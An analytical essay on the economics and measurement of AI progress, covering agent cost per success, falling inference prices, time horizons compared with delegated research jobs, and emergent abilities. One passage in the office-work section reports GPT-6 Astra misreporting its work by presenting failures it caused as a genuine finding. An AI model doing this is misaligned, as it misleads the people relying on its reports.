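Agent A is cheaper when a program can check the work for free, for example by running a set of tests. If an engineer has to spend $10 worth of time checking each attempt, Agent B is cheaper because the employer pays for fewer checks. The two agents cost the same, $20 per task, when each check costs $6.

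The cost of checking also limits how much a buyer saves from cheaper models. If both agents' prices fell tenfold and a check still cost $10, Agent A's cost per success would fall by 26 percent and Agent B's by 49 percent.

The formula assumes that every new attempt has the same chance of success, which is often false. METR found that GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its time horizon. Suppose Agent A always succeeds at 50 of 100 jobs and always fails at the other 50. Attempting all 100 jobs once costs $400, or $8 per success. Retrying each failed job twice costs another $400 and adds no successes, so the cost rises to $16 per success.

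For long tasks, whether an agent is cheaper than an engineer depends heavily on how its success rate falls with task length. Suppose the earlier agent, with a 50 percent time horizon of ten hours, costs $1 per attempt for each hour of human work in a task, an engineer costs $100 an hour, and checking is free. On Ord's curve, where the failure rate is constant, every additional ten hours of task length doubles the number of attempts needed, so the agent is cheaper only for tasks of up to about 66 hours. Cutting its price tenfold would raise that limit to about 100 hours, and doubling its horizon would raise it to 133. On METR's logistic curve with a slope of 0.6, the original limit is about 2,000 hours, or 30 times as long, even though the two curves are hard to tell apart on short tasks.

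### How fast prices fall at fixed performance

In 2025, Epoch AI studied the price of inference, or running a finished model. It used each new record score on any of six benchmarks as a threshold. For each threshold, it kept the models that reached it at a lower price per token than any earlier model that had done so. It then fitted a constant annual rate of decline to the prices of those models.

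For example, GPT-4 scored 33 percent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, and cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, a small Microsoft model called Phi 4 did better for $0.12. The fitted line falls by a factor of 40 a year. (Guessing would score about 25 percent on this exam, so the threshold is a low one.)

Across all the benchmarks and thresholds, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, with a median of 50. The slowest decline was for GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on a coding benchmark, based on six models over eighteen months. The fastest was for GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, based on four models released within seven months. The price fell about 60-fold in that time, and the factor of 900 comes from extending the fitted line to a full year.

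That result is also sensitive to small changes in score. Phi 4, the last and by far the cheapest of the four models, exactly matched GPT-4o's score of 53 percent. Epoch AI puts the standard error of its own scores on this exam at about 3 points. If Phi 4 had scored 52, the procedure would have excluded it and included two slightly later models, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Refitting the line with those two gives a factor of about 150 a year instead of 900.

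Epoch AI left reasoning models out of this study because they write many more tokens, which makes a price per token misleading. Gundlach and colleagues included them by multiplying the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged at the time. They kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, then estimated how fast cost fell for a given score. The table shows the factor by which it fell each year, with 90 percent confidence intervals in brackets:

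| Benchmark | All models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 4.6 (2.2–9.6) |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) | 4.7 (1.9–11.3) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 (0.7–32.2) | – |

The interval for SWE-bench Verified, the only one of the three benchmarks that involves repairing software, is based on 13 data points and does not rule out a rise in costs. When Gundlach and colleagues split the GPQA Diamond results by score, they found that costs fell by a factor of 31 a year in the highest group and only 1.7 in the lowest. A single rate of decline for "the price of AI" therefore depends on which levels of performance the analyst includes.

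Epoch AI returned to the question in September 2026 with *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), written with Luke Emberson. The report measured the cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in math, science and games of skill. Since 2023, that cost had fallen by about 47 percent a quarter, or a factor of 13 a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports a decline by a factor of 7 to 10 a year for games and 16 to 19 for math.

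They also found that the price of reaching a given performance level falls fastest when the level is new. It drops by 66 percent a quarter at first (a factor of 75 a year) and by 32 percent a quarter two years later (a factor of 4.7 a year). This explains their most striking example. In January 2025, an early model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do it for $0.0004 a question. The price fell 725-fold, or roughly 80-fold a year, which is about six times the average factor.

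Zhu's estimate is far lower. He related the posted prices of hundreds of models to a capability scale much like the Epoch Capabilities Index, and found that the price per token at constant capability fell by about 40 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval from 10 to 59 percent. Much of the difference arises because threshold studies track the cheapest model at each capability level, while Zhu's index covers all models on sale, including many that a careful buyer would avoid. His main index also doesn't account for changes in how many tokens a task takes. He tried to estimate the price per completed task as well, but could not establish a decline. However, his token counts came from a single measurement in mid-2026 and covered only 14 of the 87 models on Roodman and Emberson's cost frontier, so Zhu says he cannot test their result with his data.

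Zhu's work exposes a weakness in using any capability scale to adjust prices, which is that the adjustment depends on the distances between models, and these are less certain than their order. When he removed six benchmarks that showed signs of having leaked into training data, the ranking of models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998. But under one treatment of measurement error, the part of the price decline due to rising capability shrank by about half.

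### The comparison with electricity and DNA sequencing

Roodman and Bye write that AI is getting cheaper four times faster than DNA sequencing did, six times faster than computing, 18 times faster than lithium batteries and 54 times faster than electricity. The periods below come from the chart that Stewart reproduces in *The Epoch Brief*. If the four multiples are ratios between the times prices take to halve, they imply the following.

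| Technology | Period | Time for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|
| AI at fixed performance | 2021–2026 | 3 months |
| DNA sequencing | 2001–2022 | 13 months |
| Computing | 1940–2001 | 19 months |
| Lithium batteries | 1991–2024 | 5 years |
| Electricity | 1892–1973 | 15 years |

A five-year period can capture a burst of progress that an 81-year average would smooth out, so a fairer test would compare AI with the fastest five years of each other technology. The first two years of the AI series also rest on what Roodman and Bye call coarser evidence. But AI's lead is large even at the slower rate they found for performance levels that are two years old. At that rate, the price takes between five and six months to halve, less than half the average time for DNA sequencing.

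A more serious difficulty is that the electricity series follows the price of an input, while the AI series follows the price of a result. Nordhaus showed with lighting that a result can become cheaper much faster than the goods people buy to get it. AI's closest equivalent to a kilowatt-hour may be a token from a given model. At Zhu's rate of decline, 7 percent a year, the price of a token would take about ten years to halve, which would put AI between batteries and electricity in how fast prices fall.

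A token is a poor measure of what AI does for people, so this ranking is no better than the original. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen extraordinarily fast. To say that AI outpaced electricity, one would need to compare that fall with the change in the price of what electricity did, such as lighting a room or turning a lathe.

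### Why the best model can cost more each year

Falling prices at every level are compatible with rising prices at the top. In this invented market, the cost of any given level falls tenfold a year, and each year brings a new level:

| Level of performance | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $1 | $0.10 | $0.01 |
| Better | – | $5 | $0.50 |
| Best | – | – | $25 |

The cost of a task falls from $1 to $0.01 for a buyer who is satisfied with the basic level, but a buyer who always wants the best available pays $1, then $5, then $25. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, Tabarrok (2026) sums up the Epoch report as "Smarter and cheaper," which is true only for the first buyer.

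The number of tokens accounts for much of this, because the hardest problems take the most reasoning. Gundlach and colleagues cite an early run of o3 on ARC-AGI that cost OpenAI about $3,000 per task. They also estimate that roughly half of the measured progress on GPQA Diamond coincided with higher spending. The effect was much smaller on math and software repairs, where progress among the best models was only 12 to 14 percent faster than progress adjusted for cost.

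Over time, models need fewer tokens to achieve the same result. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score around 27 percent. In December, GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting needed about 5 million. Each GPT-5.2 token cost roughly three times as much, so the total cost fell only about threefold. Price per token would have shown a large increase over the same eight months.

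### Do longer tasks cost more per hour?

METR's chart of time horizons would be misleading if each increase in task length came with a much larger increase in cost. Ord investigated this in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025). He defined an agent's hourly cost as the cost of a task at the agent's 50 percent time horizon divided by the length of that horizon. If the length of tasks agents can do and the cost per task both triple each year, the hourly cost stays the same and agents remain as competitive with people as before.

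Ord could not answer this from METR's total spending, because METR often lets agents run well past the point where more compute helps. He instead used a METR graph of how each model's horizon grows with its budget per task. On each curve, he marked the point where the hourly cost was lowest, which he called the sweet spot. He also marked a saturation point, where a 10 percent increase in budget lengthens the horizon by only 1 percent.

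Hourly costs at the sweet spot ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human engineer. They were much higher near the models' limits. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour for two-hour tasks, so a task less than three times as long cost about 25 times as much in total. o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that practical use will fall further and further behind METR's trend.

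He acknowledged that the graph covered only a few models, that he had not plotted hourly cost against release date, and that METR had estimated prices for o3 and GPT-5 from those of o1, an older and expensive model. o3 and GPT-5 account for much of the apparent upward trend.

Even with better prices, Ord's calculation would overstate the cost of tasks near a model's horizon. It divides the budget in METR's graph by the horizon, but that budget is the maximum an agent may spend on any one task. A model's horizon depends on its results on all tasks, including some much longer than the horizon, and the budget has to be large enough for those. The calculation therefore counts compute needed for an eight-hour task as part of the cost of a two-hour task. METR's public data on individual runs allow a more direct estimate. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of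 $1.29, but the model needed a budget of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon of that length. Across successive models, successful runs near the horizon typically cost around 3 percent of what a person would charge, with no upward trend.

That 3 percent leaves out the cost of failed attempts and of checking, and agents may succeed mostly on the cheap tasks. If half the attempts fail and cost as much as the successes, the figure doubles to 6 percent, which is still far below the human cost. This seems better evidence than points read off a graph, and it counts against Ord's claim that hourly costs are rising. It does not rule out very high costs for tasks well beyond a model's horizon.

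Epoch AI replied to Ord that all his models were among the best when they came out, so his graph could not show how quickly the same work gets cheaper afterward. It roughly estimates that the cost falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, an agent that costs three times as much as an engineer would match the engineer's price in about six to eight months. If hourly costs at the frontier kept rising, each new horizon would start further above the human price and the wait would grow. Epoch AI adds that the decline may slow, since very small models may never become good general agents, and that part of the decline may come from small models doing better on benchmarks than in real use.

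### Subsidies, margins and discontinued models

All these studies use prices, and a price can fall without any improvement in the technology. One commenter on Roodman and Bye's summary objected that AI companies sell at a loss, so investors are paying for part of the decline.

A constant subsidy would make AI look cheaper than it is but would not affect how fast prices fall. Only a growing subsidy or a shrinking profit margin would make prices fall faster than costs. Suppose that over three years a company went from charging twice its costs to charging half of them. That change alone would lower prices fourfold, or by a factor of about 1.6 a year. A 13-fold annual fall in price would then correspond to an eightfold annual fall in cost. This is a large correction, but falling costs would still account for most of the price decline.

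Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the effect of falling profit margins from that of better technology by looking at open-weight models. Anyone can run these models, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of the hardware. On GPQA Diamond, their prices fell nearly as fast as those of all models together. On the AIME problems, they fell by a factor of 4.7 a year, compared with 11.7 for all models. Falling margins may therefore explain a good part of the larger figure, although the confidence intervals overlap. After also allowing for cheaper hardware, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a factor of about 3 a year to better algorithms.

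Buyers also don't always pay the posted price. Zhu lists discounts for large customers, for jobs that can wait and for text the model has already processed. If these discounts grew, actual prices fell faster than posted ones. Gundlach and colleagues excluded prices of zero, which they think were mostly promotional offers.

Discontinued models cause an error in the other direction. When cheap providers stopped offering an old model, its lowest price rose. Gundlach and colleagues left out such increases because they do not reflect a loss of technical efficiency. Epoch AI's 2025 study cannot register them, since its procedure adds a model only when it is cheaper than every earlier one. Omitting the increases is reasonable for tracking what engineers know how to do, but a series meant to describe the market should include them, because a customer who depended on the discontinued model has to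 pay more.

### Cost per task on the six tests

Engineers try to reduce costs by training small models to imitate large ones, shortening the reasoning that models write, and producing each token with less arithmetic. They have less control over the cost per success, which also depends on how the customer checks the work.

Users care more about cost per success than about the other three quantities. Another commenter on Roodman and Bye's summary predicted that the cost of a completed and checked task would follow a much flatter curve than the price of a benchmark score. The arithmetic for Agents A and B supports this wherever people do the checking, but measuring how much flatter the curve is would require records from real workplaces.

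The price of a fixed level of performance compares generations well as long as people still want that level. Few buyers today would choose a model because it matches GPT-4 on a science exam, so an analyst has to keep adding higher levels. Prices fall fastest for new levels, so a study with many recent levels will report a faster decline than one that follows older levels.

Dollars have a true zero, so "ten times cheaper" is meaningful when the service stays the same. But the units on a capability scale are arbitrary, so it is not meaningful to say "ten times cheaper per unit of capability".

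Prices can still fall a long way, but once an attempt costs a fraction of a cent, further declines hardly matter to anyone who spends $10 checking it. Cost per success is then almost entirely the cost of checking, and it won't fall much unless the success rate rises or checking gets cheaper.

Cost per task includes spending, which most other measures leave out, but only the part that the customer pays. It does not show what the developer spent on training the model or how much of the running cost investors covered.

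## Checking a variable against real work

Benchmark scores and time horizons come from tasks that testers wrote, and most of these tasks are designed so that a program can grade the result. At work, people give AI agents jobs that nobody designed for grading. To check whether a variable reflects usefulness, an analyst can collect records of those jobs, count how many the agents finished, and compare the count with what the variable predicts.

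### How jobs differ from test tasks

A program can grade a task only if someone has specified what counts as success, and people at work often haven't. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from Cognition, which sells a coding agent, reports that models have trouble working out what users want and respecting constraints that users never stated. For example, someone who asks an agent to tidy a spreadsheet may assume that last year's figures will stay.

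Requests at work also omit much of the context a colleague would already have. METR acknowledges that its time-horizon tasks are self-contained and involve no back-and-forth with a person, although most jobs that take people months require collaboration.

Work can pass every automatic test and still be too poor to use. FrontierCode therefore uses criteria that reflect whether a program's maintainers would accept a change, and a change that fails an essential criterion scores zero. From the previous version of FrontierCode to this one, Claude Opus 5.5's score fell from 54.6 to 45.5 percent and Gemini 4 Argon's from 47.5 to 26.3 percent, which widened the gap between them from 7 points to 19. The new version also has larger tasks, so the stricter criteria may explain only part of the lower scores and wider gap.

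People also choose what to delegate. If they give agents only easy jobs, even a weak agent will have a high success rate. If they give better agents harder jobs, the success rate can stay flat as the agents improve.

METR looked for some of these effects in its own tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), an early version of its time-horizon study, rated the longer tasks on 16 properties that make work "messy," such as whether the environment changes during the task. AIs did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones. But none of the tasks had more than 8 of the 16 properties, and writing a good research paper would have at least 9. METR (2026) raised a similar concern about benchmarks of AI research. An agent might solve textbook problems well without being able to improve algorithms that experts have already optimized heavily.

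### Delegated research at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) described how the company tracks the jobs its researchers give to coding agents. An AI classifier judges whether each job succeeded, and OpenAI groups the jobs by an estimate of how long they would take a person. OpenAI leaves out jobs with an uncertain outcome, which probably include many where success is a matter of judgment.

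OpenAI published new figures under the same title in November, using an updated method. They give the share of jobs that agents finished without human intervention:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so better agents may not explain the whole increase. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. If researchers delegated the two jobs equally often, the overall success rate would be 52 percent. If monitoring rose to three-quarters of the jobs, the rate would be about 66 percent with no improvement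 in the agents.

An agent that needs help can still be useful. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour jobs involved at least one human intervention, so agents and people together succeeded more than twice as often as agents alone. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that, in a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. People OpenAI interviewed still criticized the agents' research judgment.

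### Office work and judgment tasks

Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles, according to *The Epoch Brief*. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, explain that the tasks required models to gather context and use tools, and that Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to employees. A score of 100 percent would mean Epoch could hand the task over to AI.

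The best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria on average, but this doesn't mean they could do 65 percent of the work. Epoch would have rejected or revised all of these results if an employee had submitted them, and the models may have met mostly the easier criteria.

In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A program that checked only whether the experiment ran and produced a report could easily have passed this work.

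*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six newer models, and none of them met the employee standard either. The six included the two models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

This kind of test can hide progress, though. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If testers drop every task that AI masters, the average covers only the tasks it still fails at, and can stay near 65 percent even as AI takes over more of the work.

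In November, METR added tasks that depend on judgment to its evaluations of AI research skills. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests for AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues published these results alongside the new time horizons of about a week.

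One explanation is that reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and math. Developers therefore find it harder to train models to choose a good research direction, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was right. If so, a variable measured only on checkable tasks tracks the abilities that developers can improve most easily.

### Turning an ECI score into hours

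To compare the ECI with delegated work, an analyst has to convert its points into hours. This is possible because some models have both an ECI score and a measured time horizon. ECI scores at the frontier have risen roughly in a straight line while horizons have kept doubling, so each doubling should correspond to a fixed number of points:

h = h₀ × 2^((E − E₀)/k)

Here E is the score to convert, E₀ and h₀ are the score and horizon of a reference model, and k is the number of points per doubling.

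GPT-5 can serve as the reference, with an ECI of 150 and a 50 percent horizon of 214 minutes. When Epoch AI launched the index, k was about 5 ECI points per doubling of the horizon. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September, 16 points above GPT-5. At that rate, the difference is 3.2 doublings, so Astra's 50 percent horizon would be about 33 hours. If a logistic curve with a slope of 0.6 applies, its 80 percent horizon would be a fifth as long, or about 6.6 hours.

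The result is sensitive to k. Epoch AI gives o3 a score of 147, and METR measured its horizon at 121 minutes. Fitting only o3 and GPT-5 gives a k of about 3.6, which would put GPT-6 Astra at 80 hours instead of 33. METR's finding for GPT-6 Astra, about a working week, is much closer to 33. The result also depends on uncertainty in the score. GPT-5.3 Codex's interval runs from 153.7 to 159.7, so with a k of 5 its longest plausible horizon is 2.3 times its shortest.

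### Naam's comparison

In November 2026, Naam argued that METR's chart, and forecasts that extend it, badly overstate what AI can do in real work. He compared 80 percent horizons converted from ECI scores with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. Google's data come from the Gemini 4 Argon model card, a published description of the model. The converted horizon was 33 times the internal one for OpenAI's models and 41 times the internal one for Google's.

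He also compared each company's internal horizon with the converted horizon of the best model from any company, which was 26.7 hours on September 1. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. Dividing by these ratios gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. If the smaller ratios are based on the same internal horizons, the converted horizon was 6.6 hours for OpenAI's own model and 6.2 hours for Google's.

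OpenAI's published success rates are consistent with a very short 80 percent horizon. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of its two time bands are 2.8 and 5.7 hours. A logistic curve through the October results at those midpoints gives 50 percent success at 2.2 hours and 80 percent at 16 minutes. But both results are below 50 percent, so the 80 percent horizon is extrapolated to much shorter jobs. The gap between METR's and OpenAI's horizons is smaller at 50 percent, where METR's is a working week, about 18 times OpenAI's 2.2 hours.

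### Can the objections explain the gap?

One of three objections Naam records to his own argument is that the ECI may be the wrong basis for estimating horizons. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that measures of AI capability distort the size of improvements, and the conversion to horizons depends on those sizes. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Astra a score of 164 on software benchmarks, compared with its general score of 166. Using the software score would reduce the factor of 33 to about 25.

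Only a much larger error would close the gap. With a k of 5, a factor of 33 corresponds to about 25 ECI points, so GPT-6 Astra would have to perform like a model with a score of 141, which is lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's in March 2025. The gap also appears without the ECI, since a fifth of the working week that METR reported is 8 hours, or 40 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. The gap therefore comes mainly from the difference between METR's tasks and delegated work.

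Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies. This could affect the ratios of 133 and 177, which compare the best model from any company with data from OpenAI and Google. It cannot explain the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company's models with its own data. To account for even the ratio of 133, Anthropic would need a lead of about seven doublings, or roughly two years of progress at METR's current rate.

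Anthropic's published data can't settle the matter. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leading" means doing most of a task from a broad request under human supervision, so this figure measures how widely staff rely on Claude rather than how often it succeeds alone. METR examined internal evidence of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, but reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

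A stronger objection is that some delegated jobs are impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to find the bug behind a bad result when there is no bug. Most of METR's tasks, by contrast, have been completed by at least one person. Even in SWE-Bench Pro, a popular coding benchmark, about 30 percent of the tasks were broken, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026).

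Impossible jobs have a particularly large effect on an 80 percent horizon. If a fifth of all jobs are impossible, even a perfect agent can succeed at no more than 80 percent. Removing an assumed share of impossible jobs from OpenAI's October results and refitting the curve gives these horizons:

| Assumed share of impossible jobs | 80% horizon on the other jobs | Ratio of 6.6 hours to this horizon |
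|---|---|---|
| none | 16 minutes | 24 |
| 10% | 26 minutes | 15 |
| 20% | 44 minutes | 9 |
| 30% | 77 minutes | 5 |

Nobody has published the true share of jobs that are impossible. A high share would explain much of the gap but probably not all of it. It also wouldn't easily explain why agents succeed so much more often at monitoring training runs than at writing code to run models, unless far more of the coding jobs are impossible.

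### Hours that may not be the same

Naam treats an hour of human work at OpenAI as equal to an hour in METR's tests. But METR's hours are for people new to a project, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers in Kwa and colleagues' small comparison. If OpenAI's estimates are for researchers who know the code, the comparison requires dividing METR's hours by a similar factor. A 6.6-hour horizon would then be between 22 and 79 minutes, and the factor of 33 would fall to between 2 and 7.

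This adjustment and a 30 percent share of impossible jobs could together close the gap. But both are guesses, and the Epoch AI and METR results suggest that part of the gap comes from real weaknesses in the models. OpenAI's researchers could test this better by doing a random sample of the delegated jobs themselves. Their times would replace the estimates, and their failures would show roughly how many jobs were impossible.

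Whatever causes the gap, it matters to someone deciding what to delegate. An agent with an 80 percent horizon of 6.6 hours on METR's tasks will probably succeed much less than 80 percent of the time on jobs that OpenAI's method rates at 6.6 hours.

### Level or growth rate?

Naam claims that the gap is also widening, because OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. The evidence for this is weaker. The growth rate that one gets from OpenAI's March and October results depends on whether each month's curve has its own slope or both have the same one:

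| Curve and success rate | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate slopes, 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| Separate slopes, 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| Same slope, 50% | 37 minutes | 2.5 hours | 3.5 months |
| Same slope, 80% | 7 minutes | 28 minutes | 3.5 months |

With separate slopes, the 80 percent horizon hardly grows, as Naam argues, but with a shared slope, both horizons double every three and a half months, almost exactly METR's rate. METR found that a shared slope best predicted results on its own tasks, but OpenAI's data cover only two time bands, too few to decide between the two curves.

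A large share of impossible jobs could also make the 80 percent horizon grow slowly even as agents improve, because the overall success rate would approach a ceiling. The measured growth rate would be too high if researchers learned to avoid delegating jobs that agents do badly, and too low if they began to delegate harder jobs of the same length. OpenAI's and Google's data therefore support a large gap between horizons on test tasks and on delegated work, but they don't establish that horizons on delegated work are growing more slowly.

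## Deciding whether progress is smooth or sudden

Cross-entropy loss falls smoothly as developers use more compute, but scores on some tasks stay near zero through several model sizes and then rise steeply. Researchers disagree about whether these jumps reflect real changes in the models or result from the scoring method. The answer matters for forecasting because people can predict the next model's performance by extending a smooth curve, but usually can't predict a jump that way.

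### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a chart, performance stays close to random guessing up to some model size and then rises well above chance, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted the rise.

Wei and colleagues tested models on three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Small versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 got almost none of the problems right, even as training compute grew by several orders of magnitude, but the 13-billion-parameter version did far better. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump at 68 billion parameters. The size at which an ability appears can therefore vary, and Wei and colleagues expect that better training data could lower it.

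Experts can also misread a flat performance trend. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the network's design or training objective might be the reason, and proposed trying a different kind of model. Google's PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model of the same general kind as GPT-3, later scored above chance.

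### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that such jumps can come from the scoring rule. Suppose a task has ten steps and counts as a success only if every step is right. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and an error on one step doesn't affect the others, it gets all ten right with probability p¹⁰:

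| Steps right | Average number of wrong steps | Whole task right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3 | 3% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

Raising step accuracy from 50 to 80 percent adds only 11 points to the success rate, while raising it from 80 to 99 percent adds almost 80. The average number of wrong steps falls steadily throughout.

A model's exact-match score can be estimated from its cross-entropy loss. If the loss on the tokens of the correct answer is ℓ nats per token, the model gives each of those tokens a probability of about e^(−ℓ), and it gets an answer of L tokens entirely right with a probability of about e^(−Lℓ). For a ten-token answer, reducing the loss from 0.22 to 0.01 nats per token raises the success rate from 11 to 90 percent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors on different tokens are not independent,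 as this approximation assumes, but it produces curves much like the published ones.

Multiple-choice scoring can also produce jumps, because a model usually gets credit for a question only if it assigns the right option a higher probability than any other. On a question with two options, a model scores zero whether it gives the right one a probability of 40 or 49 percent, but scores one at 51 percent. If the right option becomes the most probable on many questions at about the same model size, the benchmark score jumps.

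Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four sizes of GPT-3, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted only fully correct answers, the models seemed to acquire the ability suddenly on the longer answers. They then rescored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct an answer, and found steady improvement. They also wrote more test problems and found that even the smallest models got the whole answer right more often than chance.

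Schaeffer and colleagues next looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from many researchers. Only four of its 39 preferred scoring rules had produced jumps that an earlier list labeled as emergent, and two of those four, exact match and multiple choice, accounted for more than 92 percent of the cases. That percentage would be less striking if most of the tasks used those two rules anyway. In a more direct test, they took tasks where LaMDA's scores had jumped under multiple-choice scoring and found that the jumps disappeared when they rescored the tasks with the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between a model's probabilities and the right answer.

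Finally, they produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of jumps. They trained networks of different sizes to compress small photographs and reconstruct them. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they counted the share of photographs with an error below a fixed cutoff, the larger networks seemed to suddenly gain the ability to reconstruct images. Networks that read handwritten digits also improved gradually on single digits, but their scores jumped when they had to get every digit in a group right.

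These experiments show that a scoring rule can produce a jump by itself, but not that every jump arises this way. Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may still have emergent abilities.

### When the whole answer has to be right

Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring could make gradual improvement look like emergence. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss improved among small models whose scores stayed near chance. They considered the scoring method an incomplete explanation for emergence, partly because they could not use the loss to predict the model size at which scores would start to rise.

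Partial credit can also be the wrong measure for users. If the correct total on an invoice is $7,342, a model that writes $9,342 has three of the four digits right but is wrong by $2,000. The edit distance is only one, but an accountant can't use the total. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes the related point that the dispute also depends on what a metric means for mastery of the task, not only on its mathematical form.

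For the accountant, a jump in the number of correct invoices is a real jump in usefulness, even if the model's accuracy on each digit rose gradually. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument weakens the claim that nobody could have predicted the jump. Someone who knows that step accuracy has risen from 70 to 80 percent, and expects it to reach 95, can calculate that success on the ten-step task will go from 11 to 60 percent. This calculation works only if the task divides into steps that one can score separately, which is easier for sums than for designing an experiment.

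### Thresholds that remain

Some abrupt changes remain when the scoring rule changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested each model on 12 benchmarks repeatedly during training and plotted the scores against loss instead of model size. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size.

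On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. These four were MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, a similar exam in Chinese, and the GSM8K word problems in English and in Chinese.

Du and colleagues then replaced accuracy on the two exams with continuous measures. The probability the models gave to the right option also began to rise only below the threshold. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved earlier, but this did not reflect any knowledge of the subjects. A model that gives each of four options 25 percent scores 0.75, and a model that is confidently wrong scores worse, so a model can improve its score just by spreading its guesses more evenly. Until they reached the threshold, the models did no better than 0.75. A continuous measure can thus suggest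 gradual progress on a task when a model has learned nothing useful about it.

Du and colleagues found that scores began to rise once the loss fell below 2.2, but gradually rather than in a jump. Their result supports the claim that weak models' scores can fail to indicate what stronger models will do, but not the claim that abilities appear suddenly. The 2.2 threshold applies only to their text and tokenizer, so an analyst can't apply it to another company's models.

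*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported cases of emergence. It cites sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in the models' internal representations during single training runs. The overall loss curve can still be smooth, because averaging over a huge amount of text can hide many small jumps that happen at different times.

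### How well loss predicts task scores

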